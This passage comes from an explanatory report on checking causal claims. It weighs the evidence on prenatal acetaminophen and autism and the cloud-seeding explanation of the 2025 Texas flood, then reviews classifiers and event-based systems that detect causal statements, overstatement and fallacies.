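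Fever or infection could also lead a woman to take the drug and separately affect the child. When researchers ask mothers about past use, those whose children have autism may try harder to remember than other mothers do.

### What happens when siblings are compared

Ahlqvist, Sjöqvist, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism*, tested the family explanation on 2,480,797 children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019. They took acetaminophen use from antenatal and prescription records made at the time, so a child's later diagnosis could not affect what was reported. The records showed use in 185,909 pregnancies, or 7.5 percent.

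By age ten, 1.53 percent of the exposed children had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33 percent of the unexposed children, a difference of 2 in every 1,000. The researchers then calculated hazard ratios, which divide the rate of new diagnoses among exposed children by the rate among unexposed children. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Before they compared siblings, the ratio for autism was 1.05.

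The sibling comparison uses families in which the mother took paracetamol in one pregnancy but not in another. The mother's genes are the same in both pregnancies, and full siblings have the same father and usually much the same home. If the drug caused autism, the exposed sibling should still have the higher risk, but the association disappeared, as would be expected if family background had produced it.

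| Condition | Hazard ratio before comparing siblings (95% interval) | Hazard ratio between siblings (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 1.05 (1.02 to 1.08) | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) |
| ADHD | 1.07 (1.05 to 1.10) | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) |
| Intellectual disability | 1.05 (1.00 to 1.10) | 1.01 (0.92 to 1.10) |

The risk also did not rise with the dose. The ratios for autism, relative to siblings whose mothers took none, were 0.85 at low average doses, 0.96 at medium doses and 0.88 at high doses.

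The effect may not be exactly zero. In the sibling analysis, the interval for the difference in autism risk at age ten runs from 14 fewer to 18 more diagnoses per 10,000 children, so a small harm remains possible.

Trump's claim that the drug is a "big factor" in autism fails on the Swedish data even without the sibling comparison. If the whole of the original 5 percent increase were causal, and 7.5 percent of mothers took the drug, it would account for about 0.075 × 0.05, or 0.4 percent, of autism diagnoses. The records probably missed many users, since other studies have found use in around half of pregnancies. If half of Swedish mothers took it and the unrecorded users were spread through the "unexposed" group, the true ratio would be nearer 1.10, but the drug would still account for under 5 percent of diagnoses.

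### Objections to the sibling comparison

The most obvious weakness is that the records miss some users. If a mother bought paracetamol in a shop during both pregnancies but a midwife recorded it in only one, the study compares two exposed children as if only one had been exposed, and finds no difference. Prada and colleagues raised this objection, and it is a strong one. They also objected that the method discards every family in which the mother's recorded use was the same each time, which reduces statistical power. The intervals in the table already reflect that loss and are fairly narrow.

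If the drug did harm through a biological process that siblings partly share, such as oxidative stress, comparing siblings could remove some of that effect along with the influence of family background. Tunnicliffe and colleagues accept this possibility but note that nobody has established that causal pathway. An illness during only one of the pregnancies is less of a concern. Comparing siblings doesn't adjust for it, but a fever that raised the risk of autism would make the drug look more harmful.

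The hardest result to explain comes from a study of 2 million births in Taiwan, summarised in Epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026). The association again disappeared in the overall comparison of siblings. But when the researchers split the families by which child had been exposed, the hazard ratio for autism was 1.75 if it was only the older child and 0.74 if it was only the younger. These results fit neither a harmful drug, which should raise the risk in both groups, nor a harmless one, which should leave both ratios near 1.

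In both groups the older sibling had more diagnoses, whichever child had been exposed. That suggests a distortion from birth order, or from changes over the years in diagnosis or prescribing. If the distortion affected both groups equally, multiplying the two ratios cancels it, and the square root of the product estimates the drug's effect. For ADHD, where the ratios were 1.33 and 0.75, the estimate is 1.00. For autism it is 1.14, with a margin of error of roughly 0.93 to 1.39, which is consistent with no effect but not very reassuring. The calculation also shows that an average across siblings can hide a large bias.

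### The evidence by late 2026

HealthDay's *Study Reveals No Link Between Prenatal Acetaminophen and Autism or ADHD* (2026) reports that researchers in Hong Kong found the usual association in an ordinary analysis but none when they compared siblings. They also found an association with paracetamol that women had taken *before* they became pregnant. The body clears the drug quickly, so a dose taken before conception is unlikely to cause autism, and something about the women who take it is a better explanation for the association.

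A nationwide Danish study that included a sibling comparison also found no link, according to CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy not tied to increased risk of autism in children*. But the studies from Denmark, Taiwan and Hong Kong all identified users by prescription, so they missed over-the-counter purchases. Their agreement is good evidence that the result isn't a quirk of one country's data, but it does less to rule out a flaw that all three share.

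CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn’t increase risk of child’s autism or ADHD* quotes a commentary in which Lee and Ahlqvist concluded that acetaminophen is "unlikely to increase the risk" of either condition. They had published the leading study on the question themselves, but others have reached similar conclusions. *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen* (Dolan, 2026) describes an October review in which the associations shrank as the researchers limited themselves to the best evidence, although small ones remained in some analyses.

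Medical bodies have not adopted the White House's position. The European Medicines Agency and the World Health Organization issued statements in 2025 supporting the drug's use in pregnancy. In 2026 the US Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine called it the "first-line" treatment for pain and fever, as The Highland County Press' *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy* reported. The FDA had begun asking manufacturers to put the possible association on their labels. In support, it cited two American studies that suggested a link, but it did not mention the far larger Swedish study, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tylenol Warning Kicks Off Label Change Drugmaker May Fight*.

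A large effect now looks very unlikely. A very small one remains unproven, and studies of this kind may never exclude it.

### The Texas flood, hour by hour

The cloud-seeding claim needed no study of millions of people. Checkers had to establish what happened over about two days.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Days before the flood | The US National Weather Service warns of locally heavy rain in parts of Texas |
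| 2 July, early afternoon | Rainmaker seeds two clouds with 70 grams of silver iodide, about 125 miles from the flood site |
| 2 July, 3 to 4 p.m. | The two clouds break up, according to the company |
| 4 July, early morning | The weather service issues flash flood warnings |
| 4 July, about 4 a.m. | It upgrades them to a rare flash flood emergency |
| 4 July, 4 to 7 a.m. | The Guadalupe River surges |
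| 5 July | A post on X shows a document about the seeding and places it "DIRECTLY over the FLOODED AREAS" |

The amount and distance come from KFI AM 640's *California Cloud-Seeding Firm at Center of Texas Flood Conspiracy* (2025), and the forecast comes from Insurance Journal's *Misinformation on Cloud Seeding Swirls After Deadly Texas Floods* (2025). Most of the rest is in Czopek's fact-check.

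The clouds broke up about 36 hours before the flood emergency, but seeding usually produces rain in about 30 minutes, according to a fact sheet from North Dakota's weather modification board that EBU Spotlight cited. Natural clouds typically last between half an hour and a few hours, according to Rainmaker's chief executive, and even persistent storm systems rarely keep the same structure beyond 12 to 18 hours.

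The second test was the size of the effect. Over a foot of rain fell. Even if seeding had affected this storm, contrary to the evidence on timing, and had increased rainfall by the maximum of 20 percent, 12 inches of rain would have been 10 without it. Ten inches on steep ground would still have been a disaster, so seeding could not have been the main cause. The size of the effect alone can't rule out that two extra inches made the flood worse, but the timing and the distance can.

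Checkers also had another good explanation for the flood. Moisture left over from Tropical Storm Barry met moist air from the Gulf of Mexico. The Balcones Escarpment, a line of cliffs across central Texas, pushes such air upwards, which can make rain heavier. Matt Lanza, a Houston meteorologist, told PolitiFact that the combination produced 4 to 6 inches of rain an hour at times. The region is known as "Flash Flood Alley", and Czopek listed deadly or destructive floods there in 1981, 1987 and 2015. Those examples show that the area floods easily, but not that it does so without cloud seeding, because she did not say whether anyone had been seeding clouds beforehand.

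The claim was persuasive because a documented seeding flight had taken place two days earlier. Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser to Trump, publicly asked the company to respond. Anyone who looked for the flight would have found it, and might well have taken that as confirmation. But seeding is an established method of increasing rainfall in Texas, so a flight somewhere in the state shortly before a summer storm isn't much of a coincidence.

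### Which tests did the work

| Test | Paracetamol and autism | Cloud seeding and the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Consistent with the claim, since exposure came before birth | Against it: some 36 hours' gap for an effect that takes about 30 minutes |
| Size of effect | Too small for a "big factor", but a small effect remains possible | At most 20 percent more rain from an existing cloud |
| Comparison group | Siblings, among whom the association vanishes | None |
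| Rival cause | Family background, fever or infection | Tropical moisture and steep terrain |

Judging the paracetamol claim depends almost entirely on the comparison group, and timing hardly helps. The flood was a single event with no comparison group, but checkers could reach a firmer verdict on it because they understood the physical process. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how paracetamol would cause autism, or of why it could not.

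Two cases cannot establish a rule about which claims are easier to check. Both were famous American claims that had already attracted many experts, and one concerned a drug that researchers had studied for more than a decade. A local claim about why a factory closed would have neither that expert attention nor that body of research. Because fact-checkers rejected both claims, the cases also don't show how well fact-checkers recognise true causal claims, or how often they wrongly reject them.

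### False, unproven and without evidence

The verdicts on the Texas flood claim differ more in wording than in substance. PolitiFact rated the claim "False" and Science Feedback "Incorrect", while EBU Spotlight hedged with "in all likelihood". The Associated Press article *No, weather modification did not cause the deadly flash floods in Texas* (Goldin, 2025) flatly denies the claim in its headline, but its text is weaker, quoting officials as finding "no evidence" that cloud seeding was responsible.

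Those two statements mean different things. A causal claim is false if there is good evidence against the link, as there is for Texas. A claim may instead have no good evidence for it, perhaps because nobody has looked. A claim is unproven if some real evidence points towards the link but other explanations are still possible. The paracetamol claim was unproven in September 2025, and PolitiFact's wording reflected that. The day after the press conference, Abels and Putterman (2025) wrote that the research "does not provide conclusive support" for Trump's warning.

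Claims about the same subject can need different verdicts. It is true that some studies have found an association between paracetamol and autism, but the claim that paracetamol slightly raises the risk of autism is unproven. Makary's claim that the evidence is overwhelming is about the state of the research, so anyone can look it up and see that it is false.

If an automated system labelled every causal claim it did not accept "refuted", it would give the same answer for the cloud-seeding claim and for the claim that paracetamol slightly raises the risk of autism. A pregnant woman reading the second answer could not tell whether researchers had ruled out a risk or had merely failed to confirm one. The label also would not tell her that, while an unconfirmed risk might be reason enough to switch from a drug with a safer substitute, the usual alternatives to paracetamol have better-established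 dangers.

The single label also doesn't show how a system reached its answer. One system might find the 36-hour gap and reject the Texas claim for a good reason. Another might search badly, find nothing about seeding and reject the claim by default, but it would get the same score. The second system would also have rejected the early, correct suspicion about the RotaShield vaccine.

Adding a "not enough evidence" label, as AVeriTeC does, partly solves this by separating the Texas claim from the paracetamol claim. But the label still groups a rumour that nobody has investigated with a question that researchers have studied by comparing more than a hundred thousand siblings. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the fact-check includes a written explanation.

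## Classifiers that find causal statements, overstated causes and fallacies

Fact-checkers rejected the cloud-seeding claim because of flight times and the physics of clouds, neither of which appears in the claim. A classifier, which is a program that learns to sort text into categories from examples people have labelled, often has much less information. Most classifiers for causal claims use only the wording of a sentence or argument, and sometimes a study to compare it with. Researchers have built them to find causal statements, overstated causes and fallacies.

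| Task | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding causal statements | A sentence or post | Whether it states a cause, and which words name the cause and the effect | "The mayor's policies led to increased housing costs": the policies are the cause, the increased costs the effect |
| Detecting overstatement | A news claim and the study it reports | Whether the news claim is stronger than the study's | The study says coffee drinkers have fewer strokes, and the headline says coffee prevents strokes: overstated |
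| Naming the fallacy | An argument | The type of bad reasoning | It rains whenever I wash my car, so washing my car affects the weather: false causality |

### Marking the cause and the effect

García-Corral (2025), in *Identifying attributions of causality in political text*, built a tool for political scientists who study whom the media hold responsible for what. She collected 4,993 headlines about the Russia-Ukraine and Israel-Palestine wars from Al Jazeera, the BBC and CNN. Eight research assistants labelled 1,238 of them, with each headline labelled three times and the final label chosen by majority vote. She trained two copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018. One detects whether a headline states a cause, and the other marks the words for the cause and the effect.

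On headlines held back for testing, the first copy was right 83 percent of the time and had an F1 of 0.87 on causal headlines. Judging from the published precision and recall, about two-thirds of the test headlines were causal, so a program that always answered "causal" would already score 0.80. The second copy did better, with an F1 of 0.93, even though a marked phrase counted only if it began and ended at exactly the right words.

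Across the whole collection, the tool placed Russia and Israel among the causes more often than among the effects in headlines from all three outlets. It placed Palestine clearly among the effects only in Al Jazeera's headlines. These findings describe how editors word headlines and don't establish who caused what. García-Corral makes the same point with "Autism is caused by vaccines", a false claim whose cause and effect are very easy to extract.

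Social media posts are longer and messier than headlines. The largest recent test on them is CausalTalk, a set of 10,120 Reddit posts from 2020 to 2024, mostly about covid-19, which Ding, Ping and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Multi-Level Benchmark for Causal Language Understanding in Social Media Discourse*. It has four levels of annotation:

- whether the post contains causal language
- whether that language is explicit, with a marker such as "because", or implicit
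- which words name the cause and the effect
- a short summary of the causal relationship, which the researchers call a gist

Five people labelled 1,320 of the posts by hand and settled disagreements by discussion. For the other 8,800, people reviewed and corrected labels proposed by OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeBERTa-v3, a small model, scored highest on each of the first three levels.

| Level | Best F1, hand-labelled posts | Best F1, posts labelled by GPT-4o and checked |
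|---|---|---|
| Causal or not | 0.83 as printed, 0.81 at most | 0.87 |
| Explicit or implicit | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Cause and effect phrases | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The printed F1 of 0.83 must be a mistake. The same row gives a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.80, and F1 cannot exceed their average.

The hand-labelled scores are the better guide to how such a tool would do on real posts. Ding and colleagues attribute the higher scores in the right-hand column to the larger training set, but one of their own results suggests that more data helped very little. The explicit-or-implicit model trained on the larger set scored 0.70 on the hand-labelled posts, while the model trained on about a fifth as many posts scored 0.69. A likelier explanation is that labels which started with GPT-4o are more regular than labels from people, and so easier for another model to predict.

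Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest on the summaries, with 0.59 out of 1 for word overlap with the reference versions. Some generated summaries left out the causal link, usually when a post described several events. Others, mostly of long, rambling posts, included a cause or effect that the post never mentioned. The second fault is worse for fact-checking because a checker might refute a claim that nobody made.

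### When nobody writes "because"

A classifier can learn to look for the word "because" in a sentence like "He collapsed because of the vaccine". "After the vaccine, he collapsed" has no such word and states only an order of events, as does "After lunch, he went home". Readers infer a cause only in the vaccine sentence because they know that people suspect vaccines of making others ill. A classifier would need some of that background knowledge too.

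Ding and colleagues found that their models missed causal posts of this kind, where the meaning comes from context. The models also relied on surface cues. They labelled some implicit posts explicit because a word resembled a causal connective, and some explicit posts implicit when the connective had a rhetorical or temporal use. On the hand-labelled posts, the best model told explicit from implicit correctly 68 percent of the time. Always answering "explicit" would do nearly as well, since 60 percent of the causal posts in that set are explicit. GPT-4o also performed worse on this distinction. Reviewers accepted 90 percent of its decisions about whether a post was causal, but only 70 percent of its decisions about whether it was explicit or implicit.

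Even these figures may overstate the models' ability. One of the paper's examples of implicit causation is that long-term isolation at home "eliminates cross-contamination", where the verb expresses the effect. Under García-Corral's guidelines, a causal verb is enough to make a claim explicit. "After the vaccine, he collapsed" has no such verb, so it must be harder to detect than much of the implicit causation in CausalTalk.

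This weakness matters because a speaker who says only "after" can later deny having claimed a cause. A fact-checker therefore has to defend the causal reading of such claims before checking them, and these are also the claims a classifier is most likely to miss.

Larger language models make a different mistake. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, September 2026) reports that models in OpenAI's GPT series tend to find causal relations in a text where there are none. One possible reason is that writers mark causes with "led to" and "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated, so models are trained on few examples of events described that way. The fault can be more severe in very small models, which perform considerably worse when the prompt contains misleading information. Alibaba's Qwen models make the opposite mistake and often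 infer no cause even when the text gives enough evidence for one.

According to the survey, leading models are accurate on short, simply structured passages when they only have to pick the likelier cause or effect. Their scores fall sharply when they must judge how much each of several causes contributed to an event in a long text. Most of the underlying tests used models from 2023 to 2025, so they are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often the best models of late 2026 still make them.

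Zhao and colleagues also point out that nearly all the benchmarks measure whether a model can identify or explain causal relations, and none measures whether this ability improves anyone's decisions. Fact-checking still lacks an experiment that gives one group of checkers text with causes and effects already marked, gives another group plain text, and counts how many missing-link errors each group catches.

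### Comparing a news claim with the study behind it

Overstatement means presenting an association as a cause, or a weak cause as a strong one. Detecting it requires comparing the claim with the study it describes, because "coffee prevents strokes" is an overstatement only if the study showed less than that.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) made the classic measurement of overstated causal claims without software in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles they announced and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a press release as exaggerated if it stated a causal claim more strongly than the article did.

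Thirty-three percent of the press releases contained an exaggerated causal claim. When a press release did, 81 percent of the news stories based on it did too, compared with 18 percent when it did not. If exaggerated and sober press releases led to the same number of stories on average, roughly two-thirds of the exaggerated stories would have followed an exaggerated press release. Much of the exaggeration that readers attribute to careless journalism may therefore begin in university press offices.

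That conclusion is itself causal, but the study was observational. An exciting topic could cause overstatement in both the press release and the news. Sumner and colleagues correctly call their finding an "association" in their title.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020) automated the comparison in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*. They trained a classifier to recognise causal claims in the main statements of press releases, then compared those claims with the ones in the original papers. They covered only observational studies, which are designed to find correlations. In 22 percent of cases, the press release presented a correlation from the paper as a cause. Universities exaggerated about one and a half times as often as journal publishers. The rate had fallen slightly over ten years, a trend that would have been laborious to measure by hand. The 22 percent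 is not directly comparable with Sumner's 33 percent because the two studies covered different institutions and kinds of research.

Both studies use the journal article as their standard, which has two drawbacks. If the article itself overclaims, a press release that repeats the claim passes. A press release can also make a stronger claim than the article and still be right. Much of the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer came from observational studies, so a press release that changed "is associated with" to "causes" would have overstated the findings of one such study, even though smoking does cause lung cancer.

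In *Can ChatGPT Understand Causal Language in Science Claims?*, Kim, Guo and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT sort claims into four strengths: causal, conditionally causal (as in "may reduce"), correlational, and no relationship. It did much worse than BERT models trained for the task, and had particular trouble with conditionally causal claims. Language models have become far more capable since then.

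Language models can also overstate findings themselves. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models. These were nearly five times as likely as summaries by people to contain broad generalisations. Asking the models for accuracy did not solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. A typical error was changing "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective". Peters and Chin-Yee measured how widely a summary applied a finding, so their result is only indirect evidence that models turn associations into causes. It is still a reason for caution when a system checks claims against its own summary of a study, because the summary may already contain the exaggeration the system is supposed to catch.

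### Naming the fallacy

A fallacy classifier labels the kind of mistake an argument contains. *Logical Fallacy Detection* (Jin, Lalwani and colleagues, 2022) introduced LOGIC, a dataset that much later work uses. It contains 2,449 fallacious arguments of 13 types, mostly from websites where students take quizzes on reasoning. About 9 percent, or some 216 examples, are false causality. Besides the car wash example, these include the argument that Republicans must cause recessions because every severe recession follows a Republican presidency. A second set, drawn from news articles about climate change, has 1,079 examples, of which about 55 are false causality. One is the argument that global warming saves lives because deaths from extreme weather have fallen by more than 98 percent in a century.

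False causality has a recognisable form, "A occurs together with B, therefore A causes B". Jin and colleagues tried to make classifiers rely on this form rather than the subject matter. Their program replaced phrases that recur in an argument with placeholders, so that an argument about car washing and one about recessions would look alike. It then checked whether the result matched the logical form of each fallacy.

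| System | F1 on all 13 types |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.12 |
| GPT-3, without training on the task | 0.12 |
| Best ordinary trained model | 0.53 |
| The same model, with placeholders only | 0.45 |
| The same model, with logical forms only | 0.57 |
| The same model, with both | 0.59 |

Placeholders on their own made the model worse, presumably because they removed useful information. Most of the gain came from giving the model a description of each fallacy. The 2022 scores cover all fallacy types together, so they don't measure how well any system recognised false causality in particular.

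Later datasets have not solved that problem, mainly because they contain few causal examples. The test sets in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* include 18 cases of false causality from the LOGIC dataset, 12 from MAFALDA and 6 from election debates. With 18 cases, changing one answer shifts the share detected by more than five percentage points.

The categories are also inconsistent. *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* merged "false cause", "false causality" and "causal oversimplification" into one label to combine datasets. Like the label in *Missci*, the merged label covers more than a missing causal link. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) uses a language model to extract typical patterns from the LOGIC dataset, and two of its patterns for hasty generalisation describe slippery slopes, arguments that one step will lead to a bad outcome. These are causal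 claims about the future, so counting only the "false causality" label misses some of the bad causal reasoning in the dataset.

*Flee the Flaw* (2024) provides 20 templates for describing how an argument is flawed, in addition to naming its fallacy. The templates cover four fallacies, including false causality. Annotators applied them to 400 arguments from LOGIC, with an agreement of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect. The task was very difficult for language models.

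A more basic difficulty is that every argument in LOGIC is fallacious. A classifier trained on it learns to choose between types of fallacy, and the dataset can't be used to measure how often it would flag a sound argument. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) addressed this by taking its valid examples from SNLI, a separate dataset of short sentence pairs. But LOGIC's quiz questions and the SNLI pairs differ in style, so a system could score well by telling the two sources apart. A fairer test would use sound and unsound passages from the same articles. The climate collection in *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* allows this, since 301 of its 778 passages contain no fallacy.

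### Rebuilding the step from a study to a false claim

Many false health claims cite a real study but rely on a mistaken assumption that the speaker leaves unstated. *Missci* tests whether a language model can work out that assumption. One example is the claim that the drug hydroxychloroquine cures covid-19. The cited study found that a related drug, chloroquine, reduced coronavirus infection, but it used cell cultures and the virus that caused the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2004. To get from the study to the claim, a reader has to assume that what works in cells works in people, and that the two viruses respond alike.

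The model receives the claim, the accurate finding and one fact that undermines the argument, such as the use of cell cultures. It must then state the faulty assumption and classify it as one of nine types. The dataset has 184 such arguments with 435 faulty steps. Three students reconstructed the arguments from articles by the fact-checking organisation Health Feedback.

In the hydroxychloroquine example, neither step is a "causal oversimplification", although the claim is plainly causal. The study did find an effect, and the error was applying it to people and to another virus. Searching only for "false cause" labels would therefore miss many false causal claims.

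| What the model had to do | GPT-4 | LLaMA 2 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the type of a step it had to work out itself | 32% | 22% | 13% |
| Do so for at least one step in an argument | 57% | 42% | 26% |
| Name the type when given the faulty step in words | 77% | 65% | 11% |

Naming a mistake is evidently much easier than finding it, but the low figures in the top row partly reflect disagreement among the annotators. Their agreement on types was 0.52, and on average a single annotator found only 72.5 percent of the steps in the final version of an argument.

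The researchers also read 240 of the models' answers themselves. When GPT-4 was given the better of two prompts, they judged 87 percent of its written assumptions to be plausible links between study and claim, but it also got the type right in only 50 percent of cases. The automatic scores did not reflect the quality of the written assumptions. GPT-4 scored 0.613 on one measure of similarity to the annotators' wording, while simply repeating the claim scored 0.611.

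*MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025) improved results on the easier part of the task, in which the model is given the faulty step. GPT-5 wrote 901 new fallacies based on the cited studies, and small models were trained on them. The best, Mistral Small 3.2, reached an average F1 of 0.718 over the nine fallacy types. The paper compares this with 0.649 for GPT-4, but GPT-4 scored 0.682 with a better prompt in the original paper, which cuts the lead by about half. Training raised one older model's score on causal oversimplification from 0.485 to 0.820 but lowered its score on false equivalence from 0.614 to 0.479. No health expert checked the synthetic examples.

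*Missci* also gives models more help than they would have in practice, because its annotators took the crucial facts from a finished fact-check. In the follow-up, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024), a model must first find the relevant passage in the scientific article. Like LOGIC, *Missci* contains no accurate claims, so a model could get a perfect score even if it would invent a faulty step for every true claim. The researchers warn against real-world use of models developed on this form of the dataset.

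### Why a flag cannot be a verdict

A classifier that works from wording can flag a causal claim that is true and pass one that is false. It would flag the argument that smoking causes lung cancer because an uncle smoked and then got it, which is a textbook fallacy with a true conclusion. It would pass "Cloud seeding on 2 July was one of several factors behind the Texas flood", which is false but cautiously worded and contains no fallacy.

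Comparing a claim with a study helps only as far as the study is sound. A headline that accurately repeated the conclusion of Prada and colleagues' review of paracetamol would pass any test for overstatement, even though Tunnicliffe and colleagues found serious faults in that review.

The tools can still help a fact-checker decide what to look at if they don't flag too much. Finding causal statements rules out few claims, because about two-thirds of García-Corral's test headlines were causal, and causal wording is about as common in the claims that fact-checkers examine. Tools that detect overstatement and fallacies are more selective in principle, but their value depends on how often they flag sound claims, which can't be measured with either LOGIC or *Missci*.

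Fan, Lei and colleagues (2025) designed *Skeptik* with this limit in mind. It is a browser extension that uses a language model to highlight doubtful sentences in news articles. Its notes begin "This may be an example of..." and leave the decision to the reader. For a fact-checker, the most useful part of a note is the type of fallacy, because that suggests what evidence to look for. If a sentence is flagged for false causality, the checker can look for cases where the supposed cause was present and the effect was not, such as the cities that had 5G and no new lockdown. If it is flagged for treating two different things as the same, the checker can go back to the study and see which drug, virus or group of patients it examined.

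## Systems that compare events in a claim with events in the evidence

In December 2025, Rebboud and colleagues published a system that decides whether the evidence a checker has found supports the causal link in a claim. It reduces the claim and the evidence to pairs of events joined by a relation, looks for connections between the pairs, and applies written rules to reach a verdict. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which returns only a label, it also produces a chain of steps that a reader can inspect.

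The system uses four event relations.

| Relation | Meaning | The paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | One event brings about another | An earthquake causes deaths |
| Prevent | One event is the reason another does not happen | Action prevents racial injustice |
| Enable | A condition helps make an event possible | Reliable internet gives students access to online courses |
| Intend | Someone means one event to bring about another, whether or not it does | A marketing strategy is meant to boost sales |

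The example for "prevent" comes from a sentence saying that the Boy Scouts of America are committed to acting against racial injustice. A commitment to act has not yet prevented anything, so even this example presents an aim as a result.

The relations come from FARO, an ontology that the same three researchers published in 2022. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that also states which terms exclude each other. In FARO, one event cannot both cause and prevent another. FARO also treats "intend" and "does not cause" as mutually exclusive, which conflicts with its own definition of "intend". For example, if a company runs a campaign to boost sales and sales stay flat, the campaign was intended to cause a boost but did not cause one.

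### From two texts to a chain of events

The system first extracts events from each text separately. A small language model called REBEL reads a sentence and returns a triple of subject, relation and object. For "The drought caused severe crop failures", the triple would be (drought, cause, crop failures). The researchers trained REBEL on 2,696 news sentences and tested it on 461, where its F1 was 0.89 for subjects and 0.75 for objects. Comparing a claim with one piece of evidence requires two triples, which contain four events. If the scores behaved like independent probabilities, all four events would be right only about 45 percent of the time (0.89² × 0.75² ≈ 0.45). Real errors are not independent, but they still accumulate across the four events. Rebboud and colleagues found that many failures began during extraction, when REBEL returned events that were too short or lacked essential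 words.

The system then needs relations between events in the claim and events in the evidence. Both texts may leave these relations unstated, so they have to come from general knowledge, and the researchers tried two sources of that knowledge.

One source of training data was ATOMIC, a database of more than 877,000 common-sense inferences about everyday situations. It covers causes and intentions but not "enable" or "prevent", so the researchers used a language model called Zephyr to generate examples of those. They checked 100 of each and judged about 97 percent of the "prevent" examples and 76 percent of the "enable" examples accurate. A classifier trained on the combined data reached an F1 of 0.98 on "enable" and 0.83 on "cause", where the examples came from ATOMIC. The "enable" score means that the classifier agreed almost perfectly with labels of which about a quarter were wrong, most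 likely because it had learned to recognise the style of Zephyr's output.

The researchers also trained the classifier on examples of unrelated events, which they made by swapping subjects or objects between randomly chosen pairs. This will mostly produce obvious mismatches, such as an earthquake and a job interview. People who make false causal claims usually connect events that sound related, like 5G and a weakened immune system, and this training would not teach a classifier to doubt such pairs.

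The other source was Phi-3-Medium, a language model from Microsoft. The researchers gave it one solved example (an earthquake causes death) and two events, and asked for the relation between the events in one word, with no explanation. They checked 40 of its answers and found 33 correct, or 82.5 percent. With so few answers checked, the true rate could plausibly be from 68 to 91 percent.

Finally, the system decides which events are the same. A model called SentenceBERT turns each text into a list of numbers, and the system compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The system treats two events as similar if they score above 0.54. The words "ending" and "retire", from a claim about a wrestler's career, score 0.24 on their own. When the system adds the sentence around each word, the score rises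 to 0.67.

Adding the sentences helps match different wordings of the same event. But a claim and its evidence usually concern the same people and places, so adding them probably also raises the score for different events. All three of the paper's worked examples are true matches, so they can't show how often this happens. The researchers also chose the threshold using results on "the entire dataset". If that included the claims they later tested on, the final scores will be somewhat too high.

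### Finding opposites by sentiment

Opposites are known to be hard to detect with similarity scores, because "prices rose" and "prices fell" share most of their meaning. The system treats two texts as opposites if they are similar but one is positive in tone and the other negative. It classifies tone using an existing sentiment model trained on sentences from film reviews.

To decide how to apply the sentiment model, the researchers tested it on five pairs of claims and evidence that they considered contradictory. It classified the tone correctly 20 percent of the time with whole texts, 50 percent with single events and 80 percent with full triples, so they used triples. The percentages presumably count the ten texts separately, since half of five pairs is not a whole number. If so, triples beat single events by three texts.

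In one of the pairs labeled contradictory, the evidence supports the claim. The claim is that morale declines at companies with strict dress codes. The evidence is a survey in which employees at firms with relaxed dress codes reported 25 percent higher job satisfaction than those at companies requiring formal attire. The two are consistent because both the cause and the effect in the evidence are the opposite of those in the claim.

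Tone is a poor guide to whether evidence contradicts a claim. "The vaccine caused his death" and "A heart defect caused his death" are both negative in tone, but the second is evidence against the first.

### The four rules

Once the events are extracted and linked, the system checks for four patterns. If it finds none, it gives no verdict.

| Pattern | What the system looks for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
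| Alignment | The same relation in both texts, between events that match or that a chain connects | Supported |
| Misalignment | Matching events, but "prevent" in one text and "cause", "enable" or "intend" in the other | Refuted |
| Causal loop | A chain from the claim's cause, through the events in the evidence, to the claim's effect | Supported |
| Cherry-picking | Two pieces of evidence with the same relation but different or opposite subjects or objects | Conflicting evidence |

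A "causal loop" here is a second route from the cause to the effect. One of the paper's claims is that poor infrastructure causes economic decline. The second route is that poor infrastructure makes transport inefficient, which disrupts supply chains, which causes the decline.

The rules also cover how relations combine. If A causes C and C causes B, the system concludes that A causes B. If C instead prevents B, it concludes that A prevents B. Two "prevent" relations in a row count as "cause", by analogy with a double negative.

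The paper's opening example shows why "prevent" is useful. The claim is "Taking the vaccine prevented infection", and according to the evidence, vaccination set off an immune response, which stopped the virus spreading through the body. A system that knew only the relation "cause" would find no statement in the evidence that matched the claim. With four relations, it can reason as follows:

1. The vaccine causes an immune response.
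2. The immune response prevents infection.
3. Therefore the vaccine prevents infection.

The second step goes slightly beyond the evidence. A virus can only be stopped from spreading in the body after it has entered, so the evidence could equally describe a vaccine that makes infections milder. The difference between preventing infections and making them milder became important to many public claims with Covid-19 vaccines.

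The other worked example is about the sumo wrestler Toyozakura Toshiaki. The claim is that he committed match-fixing, ending his career in 2011. The evidence is that the Japan Sumo Association investigated him and "found him guilty of match-fixing", after which he had to retire in April 2011. The system extracts the triple (investigation, cause, retire) from the evidence. The link from match-fixing to an investigation comes from general knowledge, and the similarity score equates "retire" with "ending". This gives a causal chain from match-fixing to the investigation to his retirement, so the system marks the claim "supported".

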